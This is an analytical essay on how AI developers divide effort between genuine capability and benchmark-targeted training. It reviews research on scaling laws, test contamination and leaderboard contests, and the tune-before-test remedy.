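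Other researchers fit scores with a log-linear law, under which each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points. If both kinds of effort had returns of this form, θ log *a* and γ log *b*, the ratio *a*/*b* would be θ/γ at every target, so a higher target would not change the split, just as it doesn't with square roots.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues instead fit an S-shaped curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). After using computing power *C*, a model has made a fraction 1/(1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*) of its eventual gain, where *M* is the computing power needed to make half that gain. Returns increase at first if *B* is above 1, and their fits for two versions of the training method give 1.77 and 2.01. With these values, returns increase until the run has used about half of *M* and made roughly a quarter of its eventual gain, then diminish.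 The period of increasing returns is less certain because the fits generally leave out about the first 1,500 hours of processor time.

The ceiling also depended on the method. In one comparison, it rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. A developer's effort includes the research that finds such improvements, so diminishing returns to computing power do not show that effort as a whole has diminishing returns.

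It is hard to choose between the log-linear and S-shaped laws from past data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two training runs and found them often nearly indistinguishable. When the runs were extended to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped law predicts. This difference matters a lot to a developer choosing where to put its next unit of effort, but the first 200 steps gave little sign of it.

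It is also unclear whether such training counts as *a* or *b*. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics consistently improved mathematics scores, but its effect on other tasks depended on the model. On BoxNet, a reasoning task outside the training data, it raised a Qwen model's single-try success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% but lowered a Gemma model's. The training was therefore partly genuine effort for the Qwen model, but for the Gemma model it was worse than benchmark-targeted effort, which leaves ability unchanged.

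#### Work aimed at a benchmark

Copying test questions is the purest case of *b*. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test set, and at around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers eliminated the gains.

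This return is strongly S-shaped, but it probably has little influence on how large developers divide their effort, because even reaching the top of the curve takes so little computing power. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads), so 100 copies make up only about 2% of the training text of the largest model in the experiment, which had 344 million parameters. A developer willing to copy the test could reach the ceiling with almost no extra computing power, so honesty or the fear of being caught must be what holds developers back.

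Developers can also target a benchmark more mildly, by selecting ordinary web documents that resemble its practice questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that this selection improved on a strong standard dataset by as much as multiplying computing power by 2.1 would. Models trained on text matched to the tested benchmarks did best on them but lost some broader ability. Under a log-linear law, a multiplier of 2.1 adds the same amount at every scale, about a third of what a tenfold increase in computing power would add, and a developer can apparently get this gain only once.

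The best degree of targeting also fell as training compute grew. A model trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations did best when trained on the 3% of documents most similar to the benchmarks. For 10²³ operations, which is beyond the range of the main experiments, the estimate was 30%. This is fairly close to θ*a* + γ√*b*, where the developer soon exhausts the benchmark-targeted gains and a higher target leads mostly to genuine work.

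#### When one kind of effort changes the return to the other

All of these forms add the two contributions together, but in real training they can interact. Let *k* be the amount by which one more unit of either activity raises the marginal return to the other. The curvature rule becomes

*da*/*db* = (*h*″ − *k*)/(*g*″ − *k*).

A positive *k* makes the two activities complements and pulls the ratio towards 1. If *g*″ is 0 and *h*″ is −0.06, all growth goes to genuine effort when *k* is 0, but the ratio is only 4 when *k* is 0.02. A negative *k* makes the activities substitutes and pushes the ratio away from 1. It also makes corner solutions more likely, because the second-order condition, *g*″ + *h*″ − 2*k* < 0, is harder to meet when *k* is negative.

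Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured a case of complements in chess. They trained models on records of human games, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles and tested them on other puzzles. The puzzle training is loosely like benchmark-specific work, though solving puzzles is also a real chess skill. It helped models that had seen few games very little, and models that had seen more games improved faster. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computing power for puzzle training rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because further training on games brought diminishing returns.

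Which kind of training helped more depended on the metric, however. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, puzzle training added little for the larger models, and more training on games was often a better use of effort. A benchmark designer's choice of metric therefore affects which kind of training improves scores more.

Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment gives an example of substitutes. Training a heavily contaminated model for longer on fresh text made it worse at predicting the solutions to the test problems, because the fresh text diluted what it had memorised. A developer that relied on contamination would therefore have a reason to do less ordinary training.

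#### The units of the score

Whether returns diminish also depends on the units. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a model that gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and cannot correct its mistakes. Such a model completes half of all tasks of length ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Gains in task length can therefore keep growing even as gains in accuracy shrink.

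If genuine work and benchmark-targeted work raise accuracy per step in the same way, reporting task length instead of accuracy multiplies both marginal returns by the same factor. The factor cancels from *g*′(*a*) = *h*′(*b*), so the split of effort is unchanged, even if a benchmark of long tasks gives genuine work increasing returns. Longer tasks would shift effort only if they made one activity less effective relative to the other, for example because memorised answers to short questions don't help with them.

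#### One benchmark or many

The evidence on document selection suggests that the returns to targeting a single benchmark run out fairly quickly, so a developer under pressure to score higher would mostly have to improve its model. That conclusion is weaker for a developer that faces many benchmarks. If returns on each benchmark are S-shaped, the developer can put the most efficient amount of effort into one and then start on the next, gaining about as much per unit of effort each time. The combined return to targeting benchmarks is then roughly constant, even though the return on each one diminishes.

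A constant return to *b* stops genuine effort from growing, as in the form θ(1 − e^(−*a*)) + γ*b*. With nine equally weighted benchmarks and a peak at 3 units each, genuine effort would not grow until the developer had put in 27 units, and each new benchmark in the index would raise that threshold by 3.

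## A contest among developers of unequal skill

The target score was fixed in the last section. In a contest, each developer sets its own target, and the best target depends on how high its rivals are likely to score. Qiu and colleagues model this choice for developers who differ in skill.

*Performance Manipulation* first appeared in April 2026 as *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* and was retitled in September. The April title referred only to machine-learning contests. The September version also applies the model to software contracts, law firms' pitches to clients and research grants, and it gives a large role to the AI tools that contestants use for routine work. It now uses "benchmark hacking" to mean manipulation in machine-learning contests, such as Kaggle competitions and the race among companies to build language models.

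### How the contest works

The organiser announces a prize for each rank, and no rank earns more than the one above it. Each contestant knows its own skill θ but not its rivals' skills, only the distribution from which everyone's skill comes. It then chooses its genuine effort *a* and its benchmark-targeted effort *b*, which give it an expected score of

μ = *g*(*a*, θ) + *h*(*b*).

The actual score varies randomly around μ. A contestant with a higher μ is more likely to exceed any given score, but it can still lose to a weaker rival by chance.

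Genuine effort and effort spent only on raising the benchmark score both have diminishing returns, and skill raises only the return to genuine effort. An expert is better than a novice at inventing an algorithm that suits the data, but gets no more out of a standard software package or a brute-force search over a model's settings.

A contestant's payoff is its prize plus its score, minus a cost that depends on total effort. The score counts separately because a good result can bring reputation and job offers at any rank. This is the payoff from the one-developer model with *p* = 1 and *m* = 0, plus the prize.

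### Choosing a target and then the cheapest mix

Each contestant's efforts affect the ranking only through that contestant's expected score, so Qiu and colleagues can solve the problem in two steps. They first solve the last section's problem, finding the least total effort, *C*(μ, θ), needed to reach each possible expected score μ. The contestant then picks the μ that maximizes its expected prize plus μ minus *C*(μ, θ).

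Let *r* be the extra expected prize money from aiming one point higher. At the best target, the marginal cost of a point is 1 + *r*. The contest therefore affects a contestant in the same way that raising the value of a point from 1 to 1 + *r* would affect a developer without rivals.

A contestant's *r* is large when many rivals have scores close to its own, because one more point may well move it ahead of some of them. It is small when the contestant is far ahead or far behind.

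### Why a pure equilibrium exists

Noise in the scores removes the jump in payoff that left Ash and Birch, the two developers in the first section, without a pure equilibrium. If scores are random, aiming for a slightly higher score makes winning only slightly more likely, so the expected payoff changes smoothly.

Noise alone doesn't guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium, though. When noise is low, the chance of winning rises steeply over a narrow range of scores. A contestant may then have two equally good plans, one with little effort and a probable loss and the other with a lot of effort and a probable win, while any effort in between is worse. When the rival's skill is known, the only equilibrium may require choosing between the two plans at random.

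Making skill private avoids this problem. A strategy then assigns a target to every level of skill, and it is monotone if higher skill never gets a lower target. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, gives conditions under which games with private types have a pure equilibrium in monotone strategies. The main ones are that payoffs change continuously with the players' actions, no single type has positive probability, and a player always has a monotone best response when its rivals' strategies are monotone.

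The proof relies on the fact that a strategy is a best response if it gives almost every type a best action. A player can therefore use one best response below some cut-off skill and another above it, and the combined strategy is still a best response. Moving the cut-off down the range of skill gradually turns one strategy into the other, because no single type has positive probability. The combined strategy stays monotone if the higher of the two applies above the cut-off. The fixed-point theorem that Reny uses requires only this kind of gradual connection between best responses. Earlier proofs had to meet the stricter requirement that the sets of best responses be convex.

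In the contest, differences in skill make each contestant's target unpredictable to its rivals, as randomising did for Ash and Birch. Each contestant's skill determines its target, but its rivals don't know that skill.

Noise still matters because it makes payoffs continuous. In an auction, a slightly higher bid can suddenly win, so Reny has to start with a finite list of permitted bids and then make the steps between them ever smaller.

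The assumption that developers know their own skill but not their rivals' fits a Kaggle competition among a thousand strangers better than a race between a few labs that study one another's releases. But even those labs may not know how good a rival's unreleased model is.

#### Scores that never fall with skill

The equilibrium is monotone because skill reduces the effort needed to gain extra points. Raising the target from 60 to 70 never takes a more skilled contestant more effort than a less skilled one, and it brings both the same extra prize money. So if the higher target is worthwhile for the less skilled contestant, it is also worthwhile for the more skilled one.

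Among contestants who do some genuine work, expected score rises strictly with skill. Those who do only benchmark-targeted work all face the same costs, so they have the same expected score. Qiu and colleagues show that every contestant joins this second group once AI tools make benchmark-targeted work productive enough.

To reach any given target score, a more skilled contestant does no more benchmark-targeted work than a less skilled one, so at least as much of its score comes from ability. A ranking by expected score would therefore never put a less able contestant ahead of a more able one, although a single noisy result could.

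This is fairly reassuring for users of leaderboards, but it depends heavily on the assumption that skill doesn't help with benchmark-targeted work. If some developers were especially good at targeting benchmarks and others at building capable models, the ranking could be wrong even without noise. Qiu and colleagues analyse the equilibrium in which all contestants follow the same monotone strategy, but the existence theorem doesn't rule out others.

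### Effort without prizes

Qiu and colleagues isolate the effect of competition by comparing each contestant with a baseline in which it has no rivals or prizes and its payoff is its score minus the cost of effort. This baseline produced the two skill thresholds in the one-developer section.

Suppose, for example, that genuine work *a* returns *g* = θ log(1 + *a*), where θ is the contestant's skill, and benchmark-targeted work *b* returns *h* = log(1 + *b*). A total effort of *e* costs *e*²/4, so the marginal cost is *e*/2. A contestant who does only benchmark-targeted work continues until the marginal return, 1/(1 + *b*), equals the marginal cost, *b*/2. This happens at *b* = 1, where the marginal cost is 0.5. The marginal return to genuine work starts at θ, so a contestant with a skill below 0.5 has no reason to do any.

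At the other end, a contestant with a skill of 3 does 2 units of genuine work, which brings its marginal cost to 1. The return to benchmark-targeted work also starts at 1, so this contestant has just enough skill that doing any is not worthwhile. More skilled contestants do more genuine work and have higher marginal costs, so they do no benchmark-targeted work either. The thresholds are therefore 0.5 and 3.

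The most skilled contestants avoid benchmark-targeted work, although it would raise their scores as much as anyone's, because they already put so much effort into real capability that adding more isn't worthwhile. The upper threshold therefore depends on each additional unit of effort having a higher disutility than the last. If every unit had the same disutility of 0.5, contestants at every skill level would do one unit of benchmark-targeted work.

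### Who manipulates

Qiu and colleagues say that a contestant manipulates if, compared with the baseline, the contest raises its benchmark-targeted effort but not its genuine effort.

In a version of the example with a prize, two contestants compete for 200. Luck matters so much that each extra point of expected score raises the chance of winning by only one percentage point. An extra point therefore brings 2 in expected prize money, so it is worth 3 in total instead of 1.

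| Skill θ | *a* and *b* without prizes | *a* and *b* in the contest | Expected score | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.69 → 1.10 | 0% → 0% |
| 0.4 | 0 and 1 | 0.16 and 1.90 | 0.69 → 1.13 | 0% → 8% |
| 1 | 0.62 and 0.62 | 1.30 and 1.30 | 0.96 → 1.67 | 50% → 50% |
| 3 | 2 and 0 | 3.5 and 0.5 | 3.30 → 4.92 | 100% → 88% |

Only the contestant with a skill of 0.2 manipulates. In the contest, it raises *b* from 1 to 2, where the marginal return on further effort is still a third of a point. Genuine work would return at most 0.2, so the contestant does none.

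Without prizes, the contestant with a skill of 0.4 also does only benchmark-targeted work, because that work returns 0.5 at *b* = 1. If it did the same in the contest, its return would fall below the 0.4 it could get from genuine work, so it does some genuine work instead. The skill level below which a contestant does only benchmark-targeted work falls from 0.5 to 1/3.

The central proposition of *Performance Manipulation* generalizes this pattern. In the contest, only contestants above a contest threshold do genuine work, and this threshold is no higher than the lower baseline threshold. Contestants below the contest threshold do only benchmark-targeted work, as they would without prizes, but they do more of it. Those between these two thresholds add genuine work that they would not do without prizes. Middle types, who do both kinds of work without prizes, do more of both in the contest.

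The proposition doesn't cover the most skilled contestants, who would do only genuine work if there were no prizes, but the same reasoning applies to them. They do more genuine work in the contest, and their return to that work may fall so far that benchmark-targeted work becomes worthwhile. In the example, the skill level above which contestants do no benchmark-targeted work rises from 3 to 7 when prizes are introduced.

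This comparison with the baseline is more robust than most results about contests because it holds however rivals react. A higher score never reduces a contestant's expected prize, so a contestant never aims for a lower score than it would alone. The same argument doesn't work for comparing two contests with different prizes, because the rivals' strategies would also differ.

Developers of middling skill can manipulate their scores too if one kind of work doesn't have diminishing returns, as in the last section's example, where benchmark-targeted work has a constant return.

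### Problems with the definition

The definition measures manipulation as a change from a baseline in which contestants already earn money from their scores, so a contestant can do a great deal of benchmark-targeted work without counting as a manipulator. In the contest, the contestants with skills of 0.2 and 0.4 behave almost identically. Their scores overstate their abilities by 1.10 and 1.07 points, a difference that someone choosing between their models would hardly notice. Yet only the less skilled one counts as a manipulator, because the other does 0.16 units of genuine work that it would not have done alone.

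The definition of a manipulator also excludes the contestant with a skill of 3, the only one in the table whose genuine share of effort falls in the contest. When it works alone, this contestant does no benchmark-targeted work, and its score equals its ability. In the contest, its genuine share falls to 88%, and its score overstates its ability by 0.41 points. It doesn't count as a manipulator because its genuine effort also rises, which gives users a better model.

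It is also possible that nobody manipulates, because the proposition places no lower limit on the contest threshold, which can lie below the skill of the weakest contestant. If the skills in the example started at 0.4, everyone would be above the threshold of a third. Nobody would manipulate by this definition, although all the contestants with skills from 0.4 to 3 would do more benchmark-targeted work than before. Qiu and colleagues' unqualified claim that low types manipulate therefore holds only if some contestants' genuine work is nearly useless. That seems likely in an open competition with thousands of entrants, but much less likely among the few companies at the top of a language-model leaderboard.

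Users deciding how far to trust a score would learn more from the number of points that come from benchmark-targeted effort, *h*(*b*), than from the number of manipulators. In the example, the contest raises *h*(*b*) for every developer.

#### Routine work can raise ability

Another difficulty is that mechanistic effort, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, isn't quite the same as benchmark-targeted effort. They define it as routine work whose return doesn't depend on expertise. To recognise it in practice, they ask whether a data scientist who knew nothing about the competition would by default start with the same code.

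The paper illustrates this with the winning entry in a Kaggle competition on predicting heart disease. The winner trained each selected model about 20 times from different random starting points and averaged the predictions, which the paper classifies as mechanistic. The winner also split measurements into their separate digits in case these held a hidden pattern, which the paper classifies as creative. But averaging over random starts usually makes predictions more reliable for new patients too, while a pattern in the digits could easily be a quirk of that one dataset.

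The mathematics still holds, because it requires only that skill doesn't change the return to *b*. The claim that routine work leaves ability unchanged needs a separate argument. If such work also improves the AI model, a contest that produces more of it does less harm than the game-theoretic model implies.

#### When ability earns its own reward

No contestant in the model does less genuine work because of the contest, although Qiu and colleagues describe manipulation as a "strategic substitution toward mechanistic effort". The contestants who manipulate were doing no genuine work to begin with, so manipulation adds to their total effort, much as the Kenyan teachers added test preparation without cutting their usual work.

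This happens because ability has no payoff of its own. With *m* = 0, the prize raises the value of both kinds of work by the same factor, so a contestant who aims higher has no reason to reduce either.

Companies that sell access to their models also earn money from ability itself. Suppose each point of ability in the example earns a further 3 (*m* = 3). Without prizes, a point of score is worth 4 if it comes from ability and 1 if it comes from benchmark-targeted work. The contest adds 2 to each value, which raises the first by half, to 6, and triples the second, to 3.

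A contestant with a skill of 0.5 would respond by cutting its genuine effort from 1.43 to 1.30 and raising its benchmark-targeted effort from 0.22 to 1.30. By Qiu and colleagues' definition, this middle type is manipulating, and the contest does lower its ability, though only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.42. A prize of 800 instead of 200 would prevent this loss by raising the contestant's genuine effort to 1.63, more than it would do alone.

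## Leaderboard races in benchmark-specific training

Noisy scores and private skills together give Qiu and colleagues' contest a pure equilibrium. Chen and colleagues instead analyse a leaderboard where scores are exact, developers know the ability of their rivals' models, and rewards depend only on rank. Ability is fixed, so each developer chooses only how much benchmark-targeted effort *b* to put in.

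A game like this can show how much benchmark-targeted work rivalry alone produces and whether an evaluator can make that work unprofitable, but not how developers actually divide their effort.

### The assumptions

A developer whose model has ability θ does *b* units of benchmark-specific training at a cost of *c*(*b*). The cost is convex, starts at zero and eventually exceeds any prize. The score *v*(θ, *b*) is higher for more capable models at every level of *b*. It also rises with *b*, but by less and less, and levels off at a ceiling.

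A more capable model needs less effort to reach a given score, and Chen and colleagues' last assumption is that this advantage never shrinks as the score rises. If a weaker model needs 100 more training steps than a stronger one to reach 80%, it needs at least 100 more to reach 85%.

Developers can also differ in their costs. If one pays twice as much as another for the same effort, relabelling its units of effort gives an equivalent game with equal costs. But the relabelled scores must still satisfy the other assumptions, and they may not if the developer of a weak model has far more computing power than the developer of a strong one.

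### Why a settled race contains no benchmark-specific training

Suppose that the game has a pure equilibrium, every unit of effort lowers a developer's payoff, and the more capable model wins ties. The developer in last place then does no benchmark-specific training, because it gets the last-place reward whatever it does.

If the developer in second-to-last place has a more capable model than the idle developer in last place, it would keep its place without any effort, so it makes none either. If its model is less capable, it must have used some effort to get ahead. It could then reduce that effort slightly and still stay ahead. Since there is no smallest possible lead, it could always reduce its effort further, so it has no best choice and this can't be an equilibrium. Second-to-last place must therefore belong to a more capable model whose developer makes no effort. The same reasoning applies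 to each higher place in turn, with everyone below it idle.

So any pure equilibrium ranks the models by ability and contains no benchmark-targeted effort at all.

Chen and colleagues prove the ordering differently, using the assumption about the effort advantage. If a weaker developer finds it worthwhile to climb past a stronger one, the stronger one can climb back with no more added effort than the weaker one used. The stronger developer also starts from a lower level of effort, where convex costs mean a lower marginal cost, so climbing back is worthwhile too. This is probably the better reason to expect the result to hold on real leaderboards, where scores move in small steps and a developer cannot keep shrinking its lead indefinitely.

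The only remaining candidate for a pure equilibrium is the outcome in which no developer does benchmark-specific training. If some developer can overtake the model directly above it with effort worth less than the prize gap, it will do so, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

If overtaking a neighbour always costs at least the prize gap, nobody gains by moving up one place. The same assumptions rule out gains from moving up two places. The appendix to the paper dismisses longer jumps because they take more effort, but that reason is not enough, since they also bring a bigger prize. A developer that has caught up with its neighbour needs at least as much further effort to reach the next model as the neighbour would have needed. With convex costs, the double jump therefore costs at least as much as the developer's climb to its neighbour and the neighbour's climb to the next model combined.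 Each of those climbs costs at least its prize gap, so the developer gains nothing by making both.

### Ash and Birch with a free choice of effort

The invented developers Ash and Birch had models with abilities of 70 and 68, and first place was worth 10 more than second. In this version, each can add as many points to its score as it likes through benchmark-specific training, rather than being limited to a single fixed amount. Each added point lowers the developer's payoff by 2, so Birch can match Ash's score by giving up 4 if Ash adds none.

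If neither trains for the benchmark, Birch pays slightly more than 4, takes first place and comes out almost 6 ahead. Ash retakes the lead for next to nothing. They go on outbidding each other in small steps until Birch reaches 73, which costs it the full value of the prize. Ash can pass that score for a little over 6. Birch then does best to spend nothing, which means that Ash needn't spend anything either, and once Ash stops, Birch can again buy first place for 4. (Real developers can't get their money back for training they have already done, so the retreat makes sense only as a plan for their next models.)

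If a point costs 6 instead of 2, catching up with Ash would cost Birch 12, but first place is worth only 10. So Birch does nothing, Ash doesn't need to defend its lead, and the leaderboard shows 70 for Ash and 68 for Birch.

### Two easy misreadings

In the abstract of their March 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues claim that current benchmarks induce games for which "no Nash equilibrium between model developers exists". They kept the abstract almost word for word when the paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. But their theorem rules out only pure equilibria, and only when at least one developer can overtake its neighbour for less than the prize gap. Some of today's leaderboards seem likely to meet that condition, but Chen and colleagues don't estimate what a rank is worth to any real developer or what overtaking would cost it.

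Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that large gaps between prizes, rather than small ones, can prevent an equilibrium. A large gap makes overtaking worthwhile, whereas if every rank earned nearly the same reward, developers would put little effort into climbing. A few sentences in the paper get this backwards. Chen and colleagues introduce their remedy by asking what a designer should do if "small reward gaps" prevent an equilibrium, and elsewhere they describe the troublesome rewards as flat.

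Overtaking takes little effort when the gap in scores is small. Chen and colleagues expect small gaps on old benchmarks where the leading models all do well, and on very hard ones where they all do badly. They are also right about the direction in which particular reward schemes shift incentives. Winner-take-all rewards concentrate the incentive at first place, a top-ten list concentrates it around tenth, and rewards that decline smoothly with rank leave only a weak incentive at each rank. Whether flatter prizes are better overall also depends on genuine effort, which this game leaves out.

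### How often the weaker model comes first

Economists have long studied a very similar game, the all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. They have used it to model lobbying, political campaigns and research races. Contests of this kind normally have mixed equilibria. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, note that the auction has no pure equilibrium and work out the full set of mixed ones.

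Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, calls an advantage like Ash's two-point lead a head start, which rivals must overcome before they have any chance of winning. When a point costs 2, the head start is worth 4. Birch will never spend more than 10, so Ash can guarantee first place by spending 6, which leaves it a payoff of 4. In equilibrium, Ash's average payoff is also 4, and Birch's is zero. Siegel (2009), in *All-Pay Contests*, gives a general formula for these payoffs.

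The payoffs determine how each developer must randomise. Birch's average payoff is zero at every level of spending it uses, so spending *x* must give it an *x*/10 chance of coming first. This requires Ash to spend nothing with probability 0.4 and otherwise an amount spread evenly between 0 and 6. By similar reasoning, Birch spends nothing with probability 0.4 and otherwise an amount spread evenly between 4 and 10. Birch comes first if it spends and Ash doesn't, and half the time when both do, so its total chance is 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.3), or 42%.

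The same calculation works for other overtaking costs, with the prize gap still at 10.

| Cost of overtaking | Chance that each does nothing | Ash's average spending | Birch's average spending | Weaker model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 4.05 | 4.95 | 49.5% |
| **4** | 40% | 1.8 | 4.2 | 42% |
| **8** | 80% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 18% |
| **12** | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If overtaking costs *k* and the prize gap is *V*, with *V* > *k*, the weaker model comes first with probability (1 − *k*²/*V*²)/2, and the two developers together spend *V* − *k* on average. When the models are almost equally able, *k* is small, so each has a nearly even chance of coming first, and the developers together spend nearly *V* on average.

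This is a much worse outcome than in the first version of the game, where Birch came first only 16% of the time. Ash could always cancel Birch's push with one of its own in that version, but when developers can freely choose how much effort to make, Birch can sometimes make more than Ash.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is endless competitive training, and that a leaderboard won't converge to a stable but incorrect ranking. This is true of pure equilibria, but there is also a stable mixed equilibrium in which the ranking is wrong 42% of the time. Over a series of such contests, an outsider would see the leader change often, with little relation to ability.

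#### Whether strong or weak developers inflate more

Birch inflates its score by 2.1 points on average and Ash by 0.9. Siegel finds the same pattern in head-start contests with several prizes, where players with bigger head starts win more often but spend less.

The pattern depends on the form of the advantage. In Baye and colleagues' model, each unit of effort reduces a stronger player's payoff by less. Suppose Ash and Birch start level, but a unit of effort reduces Ash's payoff by 1 and Birch's by 1.67. Their average payoffs are again 4 and 0. Ash now does 3 units of benchmark-specific training on average and Birch only 1.8, so the developer of the better model inflates its score more. Birch comes first 30% of the time.

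A more capable language model probably starts with a higher score, and it may also learn more from each batch of benchmark-specific data. So we can't tell from rank incentives alone whether leaders or followers inflate their scores more.

#### More than two developers

With more developers, the outcome depends on how many leaderboard places earn a reward. If only first place earns one, and the models have different head starts but are otherwise alike, Siegel's results imply that only the two developers with the largest head starts ever train for the benchmark. The third would have to train more for it than a rival with a bigger head start, and can't expect the reward to justify the effort.

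If first and second place are equally valuable, three developers compete, and the equilibrium can split into what Siegel calls a minor league and a major league. Sometimes the second and third developers put in just enough effort to compete with each other for one of the prizes (the minor league), and sometimes they put in enough to challenge the leader as well (the major league). The leader therefore has to put in some effort occasionally, even though second place would be just as valuable to it.

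Predictions become less definite when rivals are exactly equal. Baye and colleagues show that a contest with three or more equally strong bidders has infinitely many equilibria. In some, all bidders compete, and in others, two compete while the rest stay out. Chen and colleagues' game also allows a different reward at every rank, whereas Siegel's model assumes equal prizes.

### How tune-before-test raises the cost of overtaking

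Under tune-before-test, the evaluator trains every submitted model on the task for the same *t* steps before scoring it. A developer that has already done *b* steps gets a score of *v*(θ, *t* + *b*). Its own steps add less to the score than they would without the evaluator's training, because returns diminish as total training increases. If the first 100 steps add ten points and the next 100 add one, then 100 steps of private preparation gain a developer only one point instead of ten when the evaluator also trains every model for 100 steps.

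Diminishing returns aren't enough to make tune-before-test work, because common training can also bring the models' scores closer together. Suppose an abler model behaves exactly like a weaker one that has had 4 more units of training. However much common training both receive, the weaker model stays 4 units behind. Each unit adds fewer points than before, but the gap in points has shrunk at the same rate, so overtaking takes as much extra training as it did before. This case satisfies all of Chen and colleagues' assumptions, but tune-before-test doesn't improve incentives in it.

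The method works when the effort advantage of the abler model grows as scores rise. It does so in the scaling law that Chen and colleagues fit to their data. With a score expressed as a fraction of the range between a model's floor and ceiling, the law is

log-odds of the score = α + β log(1 + *e*),

where *e* is total training effort, α reflects the model's starting score, and β is its rate of learning. Suppose two models have the same floor, ceiling and β, and the weaker one can initially overtake with 10 units of effort. After *t* units of common training, it needs 10(1 + *t*) units, so 100 units of tuning raise the requirement to 1,010. If the abler model also learns faster, the requirement grows faster still.

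Chen and colleagues recommend the smallest *t* at which no developer can profitably overtake its neighbour, because it restores the pure equilibrium and a correct ranking at the lowest cost to the evaluator. Judging by the mixed equilibria, less tuning also seems to help. Raising Birch's overtaking cost from 4 to 8 cuts the chance of a wrong ranking from 42% to 18% and wasted spending from 6 to 2, although it doesn't create a pure equilibrium. An evaluator with a tight budget could reasonably settle for that amount of tuning.

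### From 18 steps to 384,668

Chen and colleagues tested whether the assumptions hold for real models by training five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Each run lasted 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step. They used model size as a proxy for ability and assumed that all five models had received about the same amount of benchmark training before release.

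The results on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, fit the assumptions well. Larger models scored higher at every stage, and gains tapered off. The 3-billion-parameter model needed more training steps than the 7-billion one to reach 86% accuracy, and the gap was wider at 88%.

Chen and colleagues then used the fitted curves to estimate how much training a model would need to overtake the next larger one. With no common tuning, 18 steps (144 examples) are enough to change the ranking. After 500 steps of common tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model reaches 91.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model would need another 5,890 steps to match it. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, changing any position in the ranking would take at least 384,668 more steps.

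The first of these numbers is within the experiment's range, but the last is an extrapolation to more than 100 times the length of the training runs. Learning curves that agree over a few thousand steps can diverge soon afterwards, as Cheng and colleagues' two fits to reinforcement learning did before the computing power had doubled. The direction of the change is believable, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figure.

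 It also takes for granted that new training examples would keep helping in line with the early trend.

Even if the figure were accurate, that large number of steps would cost little to run. It is equivalent to about three million short questions. At 50 tokens each and the usual six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training a 7-billion-parameter model on them takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one modern AI chip can do in a few hours. A developer would have more difficulty finding three million questions that still taught the model something.

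The experiment also uses model size as a stand-in for ability, which probably exaggerates the gaps between competitors. Each model has at least about twice as many parameters as the next smallest, whereas rival companies' best models may be almost equally able. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, no amount of further training let a smaller model catch up with a larger one. Chen and colleagues reply that real competitors differ much less than this. That is probably true, but real competitors would then also need fewer steps than the Winogrande models to overtake each other after tuning.

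Chen and colleagues also calculate how much tuning would deter the pair of models hardest to stabilise if the prize gap were worth 1,000 units of effort. The weaker model initially needs about 13.7 units to catch up, and the stronger learns about three times as fast. The calculation gives roughly 4 units of tuning, but the same formula would give 73 if both models learned at the same rate. A small amount of tuning is therefore enough only if abler models learn much faster. The 1,000 is an assumption, not an estimate of how much effort any company would spend.

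### Rankings before and after common training

The idea of common training predates the game. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed it to correct for training on the test task, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried it on a large scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each of 61 open-weight models, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

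The researchers tested whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that the share of model pairs on which two benchmarks disagreed fell from 24% to 12% on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two maths benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

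Giving models the same fine-tuning seems to reveal a difference that was already there, rather than simply making the models more alike. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after the models' training data had been collected. For base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78.

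This is good evidence that unequal preparation distorts rankings and that equal preparation removes much of the distortion. But the developers of these 61 models didn't expect anyone to tune them before testing, so the experiment can't show whether that expectation would have given them less incentive to prepare.

#### The choice of training data

The evaluator also has to choose what to train on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Some benchmarks have no official training set, and others have an unsuitable one. MMLU, for example, tests general knowledge, but its training set is largely reading comprehension.

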